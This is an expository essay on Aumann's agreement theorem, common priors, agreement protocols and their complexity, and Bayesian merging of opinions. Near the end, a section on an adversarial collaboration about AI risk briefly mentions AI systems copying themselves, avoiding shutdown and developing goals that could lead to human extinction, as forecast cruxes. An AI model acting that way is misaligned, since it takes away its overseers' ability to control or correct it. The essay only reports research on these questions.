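A public announcement can create common knowledge of something that everybody already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a barbecue. Suppose two guests have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see at least one messy guest. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy guests have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. At the second, both messy guests reach for a napkin. Each has reasoned that if the other had been the only messy guest, the other would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin at the first ring. Without the cook's announcement, neither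 could have worked out that their own face was messy.

### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Suppose Ada and Ben have a common prior P, and it is common knowledge that Ada's credence in some event E is q and Ben's is r. By Aumann's theorem, q = r.

The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. The construction adds cells whole, so S consists of complete cells of Ada's partition, and also of complete cells of Ben's. Since Ada's credence is common knowledge, it must be q in every one of her cells inside S. For each such cell C, therefore,

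P(E and C) = q × P(C).

Adding these equations over all her cells in S gives P(E and S) = q × P(S), so q = P(E given S). The same argument with Ben's cells gives r = P(E given S), so q = r.

The last step depends on the common prior. If Ada and Ben had different priors, q and r would be averages under different probabilities and could differ. Most critics of the theorem therefore attack the common prior.

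Before Ada and Ben speak, the theorem does not apply to their credences in the prize. Ada's credence is 1/3 if the number is in 1–3 or 4–6, and 0 if it is in 7–9. Ben's is 1/2 if the number is in 1–4, and 0 if it is in either of his other two cells. Neither credence is constant over the nine numbers, so neither is common knowledge, and the two can differ.

It can even be common knowledge that two people disagree. If Ada alone sees how a coin has landed, it can be common knowledge that her credence in heads is either 0 or 1 while Ben's is 1/2. But Ben doesn't know which of the two hers is, so her exact credence isn't common knowledge. Aumann proved only that two people's credences cannot differ if both credences are common knowledge.

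### The nine-state dialogue

People rarely start with common knowledge of each other's credences, so the theorem would have little use without a way to reach it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) provides one, in which the two people take turns announcing their current credences and nothing else. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number.

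| Announcement | Numbers it rules out | Numbers left for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ada: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ada would have said 0 if her cell had been 7–9, so her first announcement rules out those numbers. It does not distinguish 1–3 from 4–6, since each contains one winning number out of three. Ben still has four candidates, two of which win, so he says 1/2. He would have said 0 if the number had been 5 or 6.

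Ada then repeats her 1/3, which lets Ben rule out 4. If the number were 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities, ruled out 5 and 6 after Ben's remark, and now stated a credence of 1. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, so he moves to 1/3, and their shared credence is now common knowledge.

So Ben changed his mind because Ada did not change hers, and he ended exactly where she had started. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* contrasts this with haggling, in which two people might open at 10% and 90% and settle somewhere between. In the dialogue, each uses the other's credence as a clue to what the other has seen, so they can end up outside the range they started with, or change their credences even if they began in agreement.

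In one of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When the first person says "90%", the second learns that the first also saw heads. They may have seen the same flip, so this is only partly new evidence, and the second person's confidence rises to about 94%.

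The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* why every such dialogue ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. As long as the two still disagree, some announcement must split one of their cells. Bayesians never forget, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times.

The dialogue can look irrational before the two people agree. The 1982 paper shows that for any number n there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. In 2023, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite sequence of credences could be the start of a rational dialogue, unless one person announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately accept it. In one of their examples, the two agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a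 row and then jump to 3/4.

The proof builds the dialogue backwards. To put a new opening announcement before an existing dialogue, it adds two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, with probabilities chosen so that the speaker's credence is the desired number in every cell. The announcement therefore reveals nothing. The listener would know if one of the added states were true, and would then say 0 or 1. Any other reply rules out the added states, and the original dialogue follows. A transcript of a disagreement therefore cannot prove that anyone in it was irrational. Aumann's theorem is also hard to test against real arguments unless we know what the participants could have observed.

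The same reasoning applies to bets and trades. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that if people with a common prior have no reason to trade except private information, it cannot be common knowledge that they all expect to gain from a trade. Suppose Ada has a ticket that pays £1 if the number is 3 or 4. She values it at 33p and Ben values it at 50p, so a sale at 40p looks good to both. But Ben would offer 40p only if his cell were 1–4. If the number were 4, Ada could work that out from his offer and would refuse to sell. Ben would therefore infer from her acceptance that the number is at most 3 and the ticket is worth 33p, and he would withdraw. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) describes the general process, in which each sign of willingness to bet conveys information until the two credences coincide and one side declines.

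### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose Ada sees one fair coin and Ben sees another, and the event is that the coins landed differently. Whatever Ada sees, her credence in the event is 1/2, because Ben's coin is equally likely to match hers or not. The same is true of Ben. It is common knowledge from the start that both have a credence of 1/2, so announcing their credences tells them nothing and the dialogue ends. If they instead told each other what they saw, both would know whether the coins landed differently.

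The 1982 paper also shows that such cases are rare. For almost every prior, the dialogue leads in one step to the credence the two would reach by pooling all their evidence. Suppose, for example, that both coins land heads 51% of the time. Ada's credence is now 0.49 if she sees heads and 0.51 if she sees tails, so Ben can work out from her announcement how her coin landed and reply with 0 or 1. But this depends on a difference of 0.02 between her two possible credences. If she rounded to the nearest 5%, she would say 50% in either case, and they would be stuck again.

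Whether agents can agree on an intermediate credence also depends on the question. Lehrer and Samet consider two firms that each know only their own profit, a whole number. The firms can have common knowledge of a shared credence, such as 1/2, that their profits are equal. But they can have common knowledge of a shared credence that firm 2 earns more only if that credence is 0 or 1. Suppose finitely many profits are still possible and it is common knowledge that both firms' credence is 60%. If firm 1 had its highest possible profit, it could give firm 2 a 60% chance of earning more only if firm 2 could have a still higher profit. But with that higher profit, firm 2 would be certain that it earned more, so its credence would not be 60%. With finitely many possible profits, a dialogue on this question must therefore continue until both firms know the answer.

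Rafael Frongillo, Neyman and Bo Waggoner found a more general result, that agreement implies accuracy when the two people's observations are substitutes. Observations are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two newspaper reports of the same event. The two coins are extreme complements. Ada's coin alone does not improve a forecast of whether the coins differ, but it settles the question for anyone who has already seen Ben's.

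Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner call their condition rectangle substitutes. Ada's possible observations can be listed as the rows of a table and Ben's as the columns. At any point in a conversation, the rows and columns consistent with what they have said so far form a rectangle. The condition requires that, within every rectangle, Ada's observation is worth no more to someone who knows Ben's than to someone who knows only the rectangle, and that the same holds with their roles reversed.

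This condition guarantees accuracy. Once their credences are common knowledge, Ada's credence is the same in every row that remains, so someone who had heard only the conversation would gain nothing by learning which row she was in. If observations are substitutes, Ben gains nothing by learning her row either, which means his credence already equals the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

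The condition is demanding because it must hold for every rectangle. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related result for observations that are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. In the example where Ada and Ben told each other their credences and arrived at 0.21, their separate flips of the same coin were independent in this way.

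### How long the conversation must last

A dialogue that is certain to end might still last for centuries. Aaronson expected this to let honest people disagree, but *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that it does not.

Aaronson asks only for approximate agreement, meaning that the two people's estimates must come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, calculated from their common prior. He proved that this takes at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however much each person knows. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, for example, takes at most 64. In his view, the world would be remarkably different if any two people could agree this closely about climate change after an hour's conversation.

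The proof tracks the square of a person's credence, averaged over all states. This average rises as people learn more, because better-informed credences lie closer to 0 and 1. In the lottery, it is 2/27 for Ada at the start, 3/27 for Ben after her first remark, 4/27 for Ada after his reply, and 4/27 for Ben at the end. Each increase equals the average squared gap between the speaker's credence and the listener's new one. So as long as these credences differ by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases, each announcement raises the average by more than δε². Since the average cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements.

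A credence may have endlessly many decimal places, so a single message could carry a large amount of information. Aaronson therefore also considers a protocol with two-bit messages. Ada and Ben imagine an eavesdropper who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has seen nothing else. Each says "high" if their own credence is more than ε/4 above the eavesdropper's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The proven limit on the number of messages still grows only as 1/(δε²), but it is about 3,000 times as large, a factor Aaronson did not try to make small. In the example above, the limit rises from 64 announcements to nearly 200,000 short messages.

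Announcing credences can take many more messages than necessary. Aaronson constructed cases in which each announcement resolves one disagreement but creates another of the same size, so the two people need almost 1/ε² messages. With a different protocol, in which each person sends a batch of deliberately noisy bits about what they have seen, two short messages are enough. He also proved that in some cases every protocol needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as log(1/ε). If N people pass messages through a network in which everyone is within d links of everyone else, the number of messages that suffices grows as Nd²/(δε²).

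Ada and Ben may also fail to agree if their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, because the true state may then be one of the rare ones in which agreement fails. Aaronson notes that he proved only that both expect to agree when the conversation begins, which people starting an argument usually don't.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. Aaronson also writes that when Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, rather than to some compromise. This is correct for the eavesdropper but can be wrong for Alice. In the lottery, Ada says 1/3 and can be certain that Ben will answer 1/2, because she knows which cell he is in. The eavesdropper considers the numbers 1 to 6 equally likely at that point, so he expects Ben to say 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3,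 which averages to Ada's 1/3.

The corrected rule still conflicts with most real arguments. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson gives the example of a friend who states a liberal opinion, hears a more conservative one and replies. Anybody listening would expect the friend's new opinion to be more liberal than the one the friend just heard. If the two were Bayesians with a common prior, a listener could not predict whether it would be more liberal or more conservative.

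### Reasoners with limited computing power

Short messages don't help if working out what to send takes billions of years. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe a state of the world, a perfect Bayesian needs a prior over 2^10,000 states. Aaronson assumes instead that Ada and Ben can each work out the answer to their question in any particular state, and can draw random samples from the states that either of them would consider possible, given what that person has seen.

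Ada can then estimate her own credence by averaging over samples. To interpret Ben's message, she imagines states he might be in, samples what he would consider possible in each, and so on, through as many levels as there are messages. If her exact credence is very close to the border between "medium" and "high", a small error can put her estimate on the wrong side, and Ben will draw the wrong conclusion from her message. Aaronson solves this by having both add a little random noise to the credences they announce, so that small errors barely affect the probability of any message. Perfect Bayesians who added the same noise would still agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, and even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell their conversation from one between two samplers.

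The number of samples does not depend on how much the two know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). When δ and ε are both 1/4, that quantity is 262,144, and an exponent of that size puts the number of samples far beyond any computer. Aaronson says the procedure is not practical, though he expects that others could improve it considerably. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that explanations of disagreement must return to differences between priors. His proof supports this conclusion well for the amount the two must communicate, but much less well for the amount they must compute.

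*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* argues that people who exchange only credences must reconstruct each other's evidence through long chains of inference, where one mistake ruins the rest, and that sharing the evidence directly is much easier. It concludes that honest people with a common prior may persistently disagree because they would have to exchange too much information to reach agreement. Aaronson's bound weakens the part of this argument about how much people must communicate, but does not resolve the difficulty of the inferences.

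### Calibration instead of full rationality

The computer scientists Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth replaced perfect Bayesian reasoning with a condition that can be checked against a record of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. In a conversation, each person must also be calibrated on the days when the other has just given a particular forecast.

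Suppose Ben says 40% on 100 different days. Ada replies 20% on half of them and 60% on the other half, and it rains on 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Ben's average squared error is 0.24 and Ada's is 0.20. The improvement of 0.04 equals the square of the 0.2 gap between their forecasts. If Ben's next reply meets the same condition, it improves on Ada's in the same way. Large disagreements therefore reduce the error by large amounts, and since the error cannot fall below zero, they cannot continue indefinitely. The limit is again about 1/(δε²) replies.

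The argument does not require either person to have a prior, let alone a common one, or to know how the other thinks. A machine-learning system could approximately meet the condition by correcting its forecasts against past results. But calibration does not solve the two-coin problem. If Ada and Ben both say 50% every day, they are perfectly calibrated and agree without learning anything.

Bedaywi and colleagues measured how bad decisions can be despite such agreement. In their model, two agents see different things and may talk before someone chooses an action, which gives everyone the same reward of at most 1. A problem's complexity is the fewest bits the agents must exchange to secure the reward they want. In some problems of complexity c, the agents immediately agree on the best action but earn only 2^(−c/2), which is about 0.03 when c = 10.

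The agents could keep talking until the action they agree on never changes again, which Bedaywi and colleagues call lasting agreement. This guarantees a reward of at least 2^(−c/2), but the rounds needed can grow in proportion to the number of possible observations for each agent. With a million possible observations, an agent could instead describe exactly what it saw in 20 bits.

They propose to look for a good protocol directly, without aiming for agreement. Their algorithm groups each agent's observations into a small number of classes that matter for the decision, and the agents tell each other only the classes. If some short protocol achieves a given reward, the algorithm finds one that achieves nearly the same reward and whose length does not depend on the number of possible observations. The length can grow exponentially with c, and they prove that no efficient method for making perfect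 decisions can avoid this in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their approach also needs weaker assumptions than earlier work on agreement, because a short protocol exists whenever earlier conditions such as rectangle substitutes guarantee that agreement leads to good decisions.

Aran Nayebi has applied this kind of analysis to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In his model, a group of humans and AI systems must come within ε of each other on each of many objectives. He proved that in the worst case the communication they need grows with the number of objectives and the number of agents, and that greater intelligence or computing power does not remove this need. If the objectives are unrelated, learning each other's views on one does not help the agents agree on another. Nayebi concludes that people would have to choose which objectives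 matter most, because no one could convey all human values to a machine. His worst case may be too pessimistic, though, because many human values are related, so agreement on one would reduce the communication needed to agree on others.

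## The view that reasonable agents may keep different priors

Aumann's theorem does not apply to people such as Ada and Cleo, who started with priors of 0.5 and 0.1 that a coin was biased. Whether either of them has made a mistake depends on whether two rational people could have had those priors.

The economist John Harsanyi, who in the 1960s worked out how to analyse games whose players have private information, thought that rational players' probabilities should differ only if their information differs. Aumann agreed, called this the Harsanyi doctrine, and argued that two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. On this view, either Ada and Cleo had different experiences before they saw the coin, or at least one of them has made a mistake.

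In 1995 Stephen Morris used Aumann's agreement theorem to argue against the common prior assumption. If everyone had the same prior, rational people could never publicly disagree about anything, whatever private information they began with. But apparently rational people disagree publicly all the time, so Morris concluded that a theory that assumes a common prior will fail to explain important features of the world.

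Critics can add that economists' usual axioms of rational choice require a person to have some prior but don't specify which, just as they don't specify what the person should want. A person's choices may not reveal the prior either. A homeowner who declines flood insurance may think a flood is improbable, or she may care less about money if her house floods. The economist Robin Hanson answers in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that people mean something different by calling an event unlikely than by calling its outcomes unimportant, so they are not free to adjust one to compensate for the other.

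Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that in many of the situations economists study, there was never a time before people had their private information. The prior is then part of a theorist's notation for describing people's current beliefs, so it is unclear what it would mean for everyone to have started with the same one. In his reply, Aumann restated the common prior assumption as the idea that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information, which can be true even if people never went through a stage without information.

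Yossi Feinberg later showed how to express the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, describes this condition as a kind of consistency that protects a group from an outsider who trades with its members. Suppose Ada gives rain a probability of 50%, Ben gives it 60%, and neither has any private information. A bookmaker can buy from Ada, for 51p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and sell an identical one to Ben for 59p. The bookmaker makes 8p whatever the weather, so no common prior fits their beliefs. Feinberg's condition gives the assumption a clear meaning, but it doesn't establish that rational people must satisfy it. Ada and Ben are sure to lose money only as a pair, whereas Ben was sure to lose on his own when his credences added up to 1.1.

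### Hanson's pre-prior argument

Most defences of common priors compare two people, but Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, looks for an inconsistency within one person, between her prior and her beliefs about where it came from. If you learned that an experimenter had adjusted your brain to give you odd beliefs, and that this was why you were convinced that fleas sing, you would probably think it irrational to keep the conviction. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because you happened to inherit different genes.

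In standard models, everyone's prior is common knowledge from the start, so no agent can consider how anyone's prior might have been different. Hanson's construction avoids this limitation.

1. Enlarge the list of possible states, so that each state specifies both the facts about the world and the prior that nature gave to each person.
2. For each person, imagine an earlier self, the pre-agent, who does not yet know which priors anyone will get. The pre-agent's credences over the enlarged states are the pre-prior, q. Different people may have different pre-priors.
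3. Require each person's prior and pre-prior to fit together. When Ada's pre-agent learns which priors everyone received, her credence in any event E must become the one that Ada's prior gives it:

q(E given Ada's prior and Ben's prior) = Ada's prior for E.

4. Notice that Ben's prior does not appear on the right. Once Ada's pre-agent knows Ada's prior, Ben's prior gives her no further information about E.

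Hanson calls the requirement in step 3 pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum essay, describes a pre-rational agent as one whose counterfactual beliefs treat the details of its own creation like an update.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ada's prior for an infinite universe is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3. By step 3, Ada's pre-agent gives an infinite universe a credence of 0.7 if Ada gets the 0.7 prior and Ben the 0.3, and 0.3 if the priors are swapped. So Ada must believe that the universe is more likely to be infinite if she is the one inclined to think so than if Ben is. She can't also think that the swap would make no difference to the universe, because then the two credences would have to be equal.

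The swap is irrelevant under ordinary accounts of where people's temperaments come from. Under Mendel's rules of inheritance, siblings get their genes through the same random process, which has nothing to do with cosmology. Much the same is true of children who pick up attitudes from the adults around them. Some children may learn more from those adults than others do, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information, not in priors. He concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. This result holds even though nobody knew Mendel's rules before having any beliefs, because it still applies when every credence is conditional on background knowledge.

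The argument depends heavily on pre-rationality. A contributor to *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, a forum discussion, suspected that he would have had far less rational credences if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and thought that this other self would have been mistaken. Pre-rationality rules out that judgment, because it requires his pre-agent to adopt whatever prior he would have received, as if receiving it were good evidence. Hanson replied that someone who reasonably believes that a crazy programmer would have given him crazy beliefs is indeed not pre-rational. His narrower aim was to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, do not agree to disagree.

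That reply concedes a lot. Most people think their upbringing could have left them with worse judgement, so few are already pre-rational. The condition also doesn't specify what Ada should do when she finds that her prior and pre-prior clash. She could give up her 0.7, or she could decide that her pre-agent shouldn't trust whichever prior she happens to get. The remaining problem for Ada is that she has no evidence that her prior came from a better process than Ben's did.

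### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about evidence. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence makes only one attitude to a claim fully rational, so if two people with the same total evidence have different credences, at least one is not fully rational. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one credence fully rational. For a Bayesian, uniqueness means that there is a single rational prior, which everyone should update on their evidence.

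Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 with the following argument. Suppose a juror's evidence makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. The juror could form one of these beliefs by studying the evidence carefully, or she could swallow a pill that gives her one at random. Either way, her evidence would permit the belief, so White asks what advantage careful study has if she wants the truth. It seems absurd that it has none, and he concludes that evidence is never permissive in this way.

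Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that the juror believes her own standards for weighing evidence tend to lead to the truth. The juror can therefore expect reasoning to be more reliable than the pill, even though another juror with different standards could rationally reach the opposite verdict. Contrary to Hanson, Schoenfield also concluded that if the evidence is permissive, learning that you have your standards because of where you grew up need not make you less confident.

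Defenders of uniqueness can ask why the juror trusts her standards more than equally rational alternatives. Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec answered with an example in which people have good reason to rely on their own reasoning without ranking it above anyone else's. Ten people have the same evidence but reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine of them reach the true answer and one reaches the false one. The person who is wrong changes unpredictably, so each is right 90% of the time. A pill that made someone believe one of two answers at random would make them right only half the time, so each person has a good reason to prefer reasoning to the pill.

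This is the better answer to White, but it supports less disagreement than a permissivist might want. Suppose two people from the room talk and find that they disagree. One of them must be the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be, so both should lower their confidence from 90% to 50%. If they learn how the other eight voted, they should both join the majority. The example shows that people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions when they reason separately, but it gives them no reason to keep those conclusions after they have talked.

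### Four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof

Morris's argument against common priors can also be used against uniqueness. Scientists exchange views for decades, and jurors debate a verdict through a long trial, yet they can end up with different credences and know that they differ. If a common prior makes this impossible for rational people, then either the scientists and jurors are irrational or there is no single rational prior. Lederman points out that even many subjective Bayesians should worry, because they would expect scientists with the same training to have nearly the same prior about their own field.

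He responds that a common prior does not make such disagreement impossible. Aumann's proof also requires four things to be common knowledge: which prior the people share, that each of them updates by Bayes' theorem, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that each has updated only on truths. The usual arguments for these assumptions support at most that they are true, not that they are common knowledge.

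To see what happens without the first one, suppose two people, whom Lederman calls Evens and Odds, consider whether the number rolled on a die is even. Evens learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number. She has a uniform prior, so her credence that it is even is always 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is low (1–3) or high (4–6). If it is low, he has the same uniform prior as Evens, and his credence is 1/3. If it were high, he would have a different prior, which gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. His credence would then be (1/9 + 1/9) / (6/9), which is also 1/3.

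The die lands on 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior and both have updated correctly. It is common knowledge that her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3, since these would be their credences whatever the number. They agree to disagree because the prior is not common knowledge. Odds cannot rule out a 3. If the number were 3, Evens could not rule out a 4, and if it were 4, Odds would have the other prior. Aumann's proof uses a single prior to add up one person's credences over several cells, but no single prior covers both of Odds's cells here.

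With a uniform prior in every state, Odds's credence in a high number would be 2/3, so the two would come to agree by announcing their credences in turn, as in the lottery.

Lederman gives another example, with seven states, in which two people have credences of 2/3 and 1/2 even though it is common knowledge that they have the same prior. They lack common knowledge of which prior it is. A defender of uniqueness could object that rational people would work out the one rational prior by thought alone. Lederman answers that the rational prior may depend on physical facts that nobody can know by thought alone, and that even if it doesn't, certainty about it can be unreasonable. He is not certain whether the rational prior gives the hypothesis that spacetime is supersymmetric a probability below one half, and he thinks anyone who is certain is overconfident.

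The third assumption fails for people with imperfect eyesight. Clarisse looks from a distance at one of six rectangles, chosen at random, and cannot detect differences in height or width of less than 0.6 cm. If she sees the 10 by 10 cm rectangle, she knows that it is not the 10 by 11 one. But she cannot rule out that it is 10.5 by 10.5, and if it were, she could not rule out 10 by 11. So she knows that it is not 10 by 11 without knowing that she knows this. Lederman chose the sizes so that, whichever rectangle she sees, exactly half of those she cannot rule out are among the four "extreme" ones. Her credence that the rectangle is extreme is therefore always 1/2, while Walter, who sees nothing, has a credence of 4/6, and both credences are common knowledge.

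A longer version adds two outcomes in which Clarisse sees a card listing the two possible sizes. Her knowledge has no flaws when she sees a card, but she and Walter still disagree, with probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8 respectively, because Walter cannot tell that she has seen one.

These examples depend on carefully chosen numbers. If Odds's second prior assigned 5 a probability of 1/2 instead of 4/9, with the rest divided equally among the other numbers, his credence would reveal which prior he had. Lederman admits that some of his finite examples feel artificial, but he expects similar effects from realistic uncertainty about priors, which covers a range of values.

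Lederman's example for the fourth assumption needs no such tuning. One person only has to allow that the other may have made a mistake, as people in real arguments nearly always do. Two people, Yes and Maybe, share a prior of 1/2 for a claim. Yes is now certain that the claim is true, and she is right. Maybe thinks that Yes would be certain even if it were false, so Maybe learns nothing from her certainty and stays at 1/2. Neither has a false belief, and each knows what the other thinks. Lederman's examples thus weaken Aaronson's conclusion that persistent disagreement must come from different priors.

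### Ambiguous words and nearly common priors

Halpern and the economist Willemien Kets found that people with a common prior can also agree to disagree if they mean different things by the same words. Suppose Ada and Ben both give a 20% chance to a high above 30 degrees tomorrow and another 20% to a high between 25 and 30. Ada calls any day above 25 degrees hot, while Ben uses the word only for days above 30. It can then be common knowledge that her credence in "tomorrow will be hot" is 40% and his is 20%, even though they expect the same weather.

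In a debate about a complicated subject, disagreement that comes from different priors can be hard to separate from disagreement about facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, tries to separate them by sorting each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

In *Almost Common Priors* (2013), Ziv Hellman defined a distance, δ, between a group's beliefs and the nearest beliefs that a common prior could produce. He proved that people who bet with each other cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain more than δ times the largest amount at stake. If δ is 0.05 and at most £10 can change hands, Ada and Ben cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain more than 50p. The distance can shrink but not grow as people receive more information. Aumann's result therefore holds approximately when priors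 are different but close, and large disagreements that survive common knowledge require either priors that are far apart or a failure of one of the other assumptions.

### Are disagreements honest?

Tyler Cowen and Hanson applied Aumann's theorem to ordinary arguments in *Are Disagreements Honest?* They observed that people knowingly disagree all the time and rarely treat an opponent's opinion as weighty evidence. They thought most of this could be explained by random influences on belief and by priors that favour each person's own reasoning over other people's. Yet people usually disapprove of such self-favouring priors when they criticise someone else. Cowen and Hanson inferred that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people exempt themselves from standards they apply to everyone else.

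Some people reply that the theorem does not apply to real disagreements. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practical disagreements. It adds that whatever makes it hard for people to share data can also make it hard for their honest credences to become common knowledge. Lederman's examples show that much else can fail even if the priors are the same.

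A reader of Hanson's blog raised a different objection, based on the paper's example of John and Mary, who glimpse a car and form different impressions of its colour and age. The reader asked whether such impressions were valid priors with a special origin. Under Hanson's definitions, they are information rather than priors. John cannot show Mary what he saw, but he can tell her how confident he is, and she can take that into account. This works if Mary thinks John's eyesight and honesty are about as good as her own. If she doesn't, she needs a reason for doubting him that he couldn't equally well give for doubting her, and Cowen and Hanson doubt that most people have one.

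The charge of dishonesty is harder to sustain than the charge of bias. Someone can sincerely believe that she has weighed an argument better than her opponent, and sometimes she is right. Most people believe this of themselves, which is good evidence that many are wrong but doesn't show which ones.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Few studies have recorded what happens when people who strongly disagree spend weeks trying to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one that ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned group consisted of eleven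 experts on AI or related subjects. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would be expected to change their views on the risk the most. These questions would usually be resolved by 2030.

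| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

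The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, but many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments. To move from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% by Bayes' theorem, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to engage or to understand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results was less sure, because the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

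Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. It had hoped for more, but noted that people would probably disagree less already if a single question could remove most of a disagreement.

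The groups differed much more about the long run. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups did expect very capable AI this century, and both thought there was a substantial chance of severe harm within a thousand years, which could mean extinction, a large fall in population, or very low well-being.

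The institute found that these disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points are the closest thing in the study to different priors. Both groups could accept both observations and still disagree about which is the better guide to AI, and Bayes' theorem does not settle that disagreement.

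The study cannot show that different priors caused the gap. Each group may have thought the other simply mistaken, like Maybe in Lederman's example, or trusted its own reasoning too much, as Cowen and Hanson would suspect. The sample was also small, at 22 people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't measure how often long discussions fail. Participants did treat some opinions as evidence, since one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

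Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030. The institute expects the answers to show whose short-term forecasts were better, but leaves open how much anyone should then change their mind about 2100.

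## Does shared evidence remove differences of prior?

Bayesians who allow different priors often add that the choice hardly matters, because enough shared evidence will make people's beliefs converge. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that this merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart use the name "the optimistic thesis about learning" for the general idea that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. They think the thesis is false, although a famous theorem seems to support it.

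### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962. Two people watch the same endless sequence of events and update by Bayes' theorem. Let P be the first person's prior over all possible sequences and Q the second person's. The theorem requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that for every event E,

if Q(E) = 0, then P(E) = 0.

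If the second person doesn't rule out anything the first thinks possible, the first gives a probability of 1 to their predictions merging. If the first doesn't rule out anything the second thinks possible either, both give a probability of 1 to their predictions merging.

The theorem implies a strong form of merging, in which the largest difference between the two people's probabilities, across all future events, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that for a coin these events include the next flip, or more than half of the remaining flips, landing heads.

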